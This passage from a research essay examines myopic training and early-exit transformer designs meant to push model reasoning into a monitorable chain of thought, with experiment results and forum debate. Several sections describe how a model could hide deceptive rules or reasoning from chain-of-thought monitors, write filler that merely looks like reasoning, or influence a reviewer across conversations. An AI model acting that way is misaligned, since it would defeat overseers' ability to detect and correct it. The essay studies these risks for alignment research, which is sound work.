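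Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment, who ran the 2022 InstructGPT experiment described earlier, suggest that partial myopia has a more ordinary benefit. They think a model that looks ahead may be harder to train towards the behaviour developers want, because it has many more ways to behave. Suppose developers score whole answers and penalise false statements more than evasive ones. A model that foresees where an answer is heading could learn to dodge difficult technical questions or be deliberately vague. A model adjusted one token at a time would have less incentive to steer away from a question from the first word of its answer.

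### Pushing reasoning into the text

Another proposed benefit of partial myopia is that it might force a model to write out more of its reasoning in its chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. Developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but it doesn't show the computation that passes between positions as hidden states. Partial myopia would reduce that computation.

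Viswanathan, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, try to make a model write out more of its reasoning by letting it stop partway through its layers. They first considered training small models to write long chains of thought, since a shallow network can do less hidden reasoning. They rejected this because reinforcement learning improves models much less efficiently than pretraining does, so a small model would need far more training to match a larger one. Some steps, such as recalling a fact, also seem more efficient to do inside a single pass than to write out. Their design keeps the deep network and discourages it from using more layers than the next token requires.

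The design adds a small exit head after every fifth layer. Each head reads the hidden state and outputs a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its hidden state passes unchanged through the remaining layers to the output matrix. For example, if the first head outputs 0.2 and the second outputs 0.5, the model stops at the first head 20% of the time and at the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

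The first of two training stages compares each intermediate layer's prediction with the last layer's. The closer the two are, the higher the exit probability the model learns for that layer. This standard is prediction-myopic because it ignores anything the skipped layers would have computed for later positions.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on whole answers. The symbol α sets the price of depth:

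reward = task reward − α × (average exit layer) − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

This stage can restore the model's incentive to compute for future tokens. If deep computation at an easy token improves the final answer, the model can earn more reward by not exiting early there. The penalty applies to the average number of layers used per token, so using ten extra layers at one token in a 1,000-token answer raises that average by only 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages heavy hidden computation at every token much more than it discourages the same computation at a few important tokens.

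Viswanathan and colleagues tested the first stage on a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They varied how closely an intermediate prediction had to match the final one and had GPT-5 rate the coherence of the model's answers to 50 school mathematics problems.

| Match required | Coherence out of 10 | Tokens with an early exit | Average layers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% |
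| Loose | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% |
| Middle | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% |
| Strict | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% |
| Strictest | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% |
| Original model | 8.9 | none | 0% |

The chosen setting, the middle one, saves fewer than two of the 28 layers on an average token. The loosest setting saves about six, but the model's answers become nearly incoherent.

Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues reported on the second stage in March 2026, in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*. They trained a model with four billion parameters on questions about what people in a story know and believe. Over five runs, the average share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, which was higher than the original model's, but coherence stayed slightly below the original model's level.

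The rise in accuracy shows that early exits didn't prevent learning, but it isn't evidence that they helped, since reinforcement learning on these questions would probably have raised accuracy without them. Each evaluation used only 60 questions, so the sampling error is about six percentage points.

The model learned mainly to skip its last layer, but it stopped earlier on very predictable tokens, such as "-talk" in "walkie-talkie". I doubt that this removes much hidden planning, because a plan that forms halfway through a network would survive exits near the end. In the 28-layer model, most early exits came between layers 20 and 25, while in Gemma-3-27B, information about the coming rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30 of 62.

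A more direct method would keep myopic training's block on gradients between positions but credit each token with the reward that its whole answer receives. Training would then reinforce tokens that help later reasoning, but it would not adjust earlier hidden states to help that reasoning, except through shared weights. The model would have an incentive to prepare in writing, but it would no longer be consequence-blind.

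### How much the text reveals

More written reasoning helps overseers only if it reflects what the model is doing. Pavlova and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, Emmons et al. and Arnav et al., as evidence that models often struggle with complex tasks unless they reason step by step in writing. A monitor is therefore most likely to catch a plan that is too complicated for the model to work out without writing it out.

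A simple plan might never appear in a model's visible reasoning, because a model that has learned a rule such as "behave well until deployed" can follow it without a long chain of reasoning. An overseer could therefore read every word of a deceptive answer without finding the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 also does better with irrelevant filler, which suggests that some useful computation can happen without visible reasoning.

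Training can also make the text less informative. Pavlova and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), among others, on the risk that pressure on the chain of thought hides unwanted reasoning from a monitor without preventing it. Drori and colleagues (2025) argue that supervising only the output can have the same effect. For example, the ordinary model in the loan experiment hid nationality in its tone.

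Early exits don't penalize what a chain of thought contains, and the KL term discourages the model from drifting into a private code. But Viswanathan and colleagues warn that a model might settle on its answer in the early layers, then write filler that looks like reasoning just to gain more passes through the network. They propose testing whether the answer depends on the visible reasoning by replacing tokens in the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

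Neither publication reports such a test. Pavlova and colleagues say they did not verify the effect on monitoring, so their results support the claim that a model can learn to use slightly less depth, but don't yet show that it writes down more of what it computes.

### The price in capability

Experiments with Pythia suggest that preparation becomes more valuable in larger models. If so, developers of the most capable systems would lose the most performance by enforcing myopia. Partial methods let them choose how much performance to give up, but the early-exit results show that the loss can grow quickly. Going from the strictest setting to the loosest saved about five more layers per token but reduced coherence from 8.5 to 1.1.

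Viswanathan and colleagues hope that skipping layers could reduce computation overall. Longer answers can easily cancel the saving, though. A model that uses 95% of its layers saves computation only if its answers get less than about 5% longer, and the method is meant to make models write down more of their reasoning. Longer answers also take more time to produce, because a model generates its tokens one after another.

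Competition could matter more than the cost of any one answer. Developers may move to designs that reason entirely in internal vectors, which some researchers call neuralese. A forum commenter argued that legible intermediate steps can improve the best systems for a while, but larger systems trained end to end will win in the long run. The commenter also pointed out that much valuable work, such as programming and mathematics, is already done in writing. In those fields, visible reasoning might stay competitive for long enough to be useful.

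### Whether next-token myopia is the right thing to measure

These costs are hard to justify if next-token myopia has little to do with dangerous behaviour, as several people suspected in the 2022 discussion of the InstructGPT experiment. One commenter wrote that the probability of deceptive alignment is mostly what matters, and that myopia is relevant only as far as looking ahead within a text resembles the thinking that deception requires. The commenter doubted that looking ahead was among the five most important risk factors, and thought it would be better to look for the largest ones or for ways to monitor them.

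One of the experimenters answered the commenter's technical points but said he was still thinking about this one. The original post contains part of an answer. Murphy and Kinniment expect deceptive alignment to be extremely difficult to detect in an advanced system, and consider non-myopia a likely precursor that researchers could look for earlier. In a separate reply, one of them suggested that a model which never sacrifices accuracy on the next token is at least plausibly exempt from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as power. The same researcher conceded that such a model could still simulate a character who seeks power.

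A commenter called Adly objected that next-token myopia is a compelling metaphor rather than a useful technical concept, because looking ahead within a sentence may have nothing to do with looking ahead over the timescales on which actions matter. Adly argued that beam search would remove almost all myopia within a sentence, but found it hard to believe that it would change whether a model is aligned. Murphy replied that he and Kinniment weren't sure they had understood, and asked Adly to say more.

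Beam search is a good objection to judging myopia from output alone, but a weaker objection to treating myopia as a property of training. The objection about timescale is stronger. At γ = 0.9 per token, a model could plan whole sentences and still ignore anything that happens next week. If γ = 0 at every token, we can infer that the model also ignores next week's rewards, but once a model is partly non-myopic within a text, we can infer little about its longer horizons from how non-myopic it is there.

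Other commenters wanted to measure regard for the future across separate conversations. One would call a model non-myopic only if it gave something up now for a benefit in a later episode. Another thought such behavior would clearly violate how developers intend language models to work, since each completion is supposed to depend only on the prompt and the training data. Replying to the first commenter, one author preferred next-token myopia because it should be easier to verify, but was interested in the longer horizon if anyone found a way to check it.

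Aidan O'Gara had suggested a test of this kind after reading a draft of the post. He counts two pieces of text as part of the same episode if the model used one to write the other. He thought it would be much more surprising if a model wrote one answer to raise the reward for another written without using the first, for example by influencing the person who reviews both. Murphy and Kinniment added the idea to their list of future experiments. They would have been very surprised by a positive result in any variant of GPT-3, but expected the test to become more interesting as models grew more capable.

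I think regard for reward in other conversations is more relevant to deception than a myopia gap. A precursor is useful as a warning only if safe models usually lack it, and ordinary training gives every transformer an incentive to prepare for later tokens. A detector for such preparation would probably flag nearly all current language models, including those with no aims beyond the text. Regard for reward in other conversations would be a much rarer and more specific warning, although a model that hides its aims might hide that as well.
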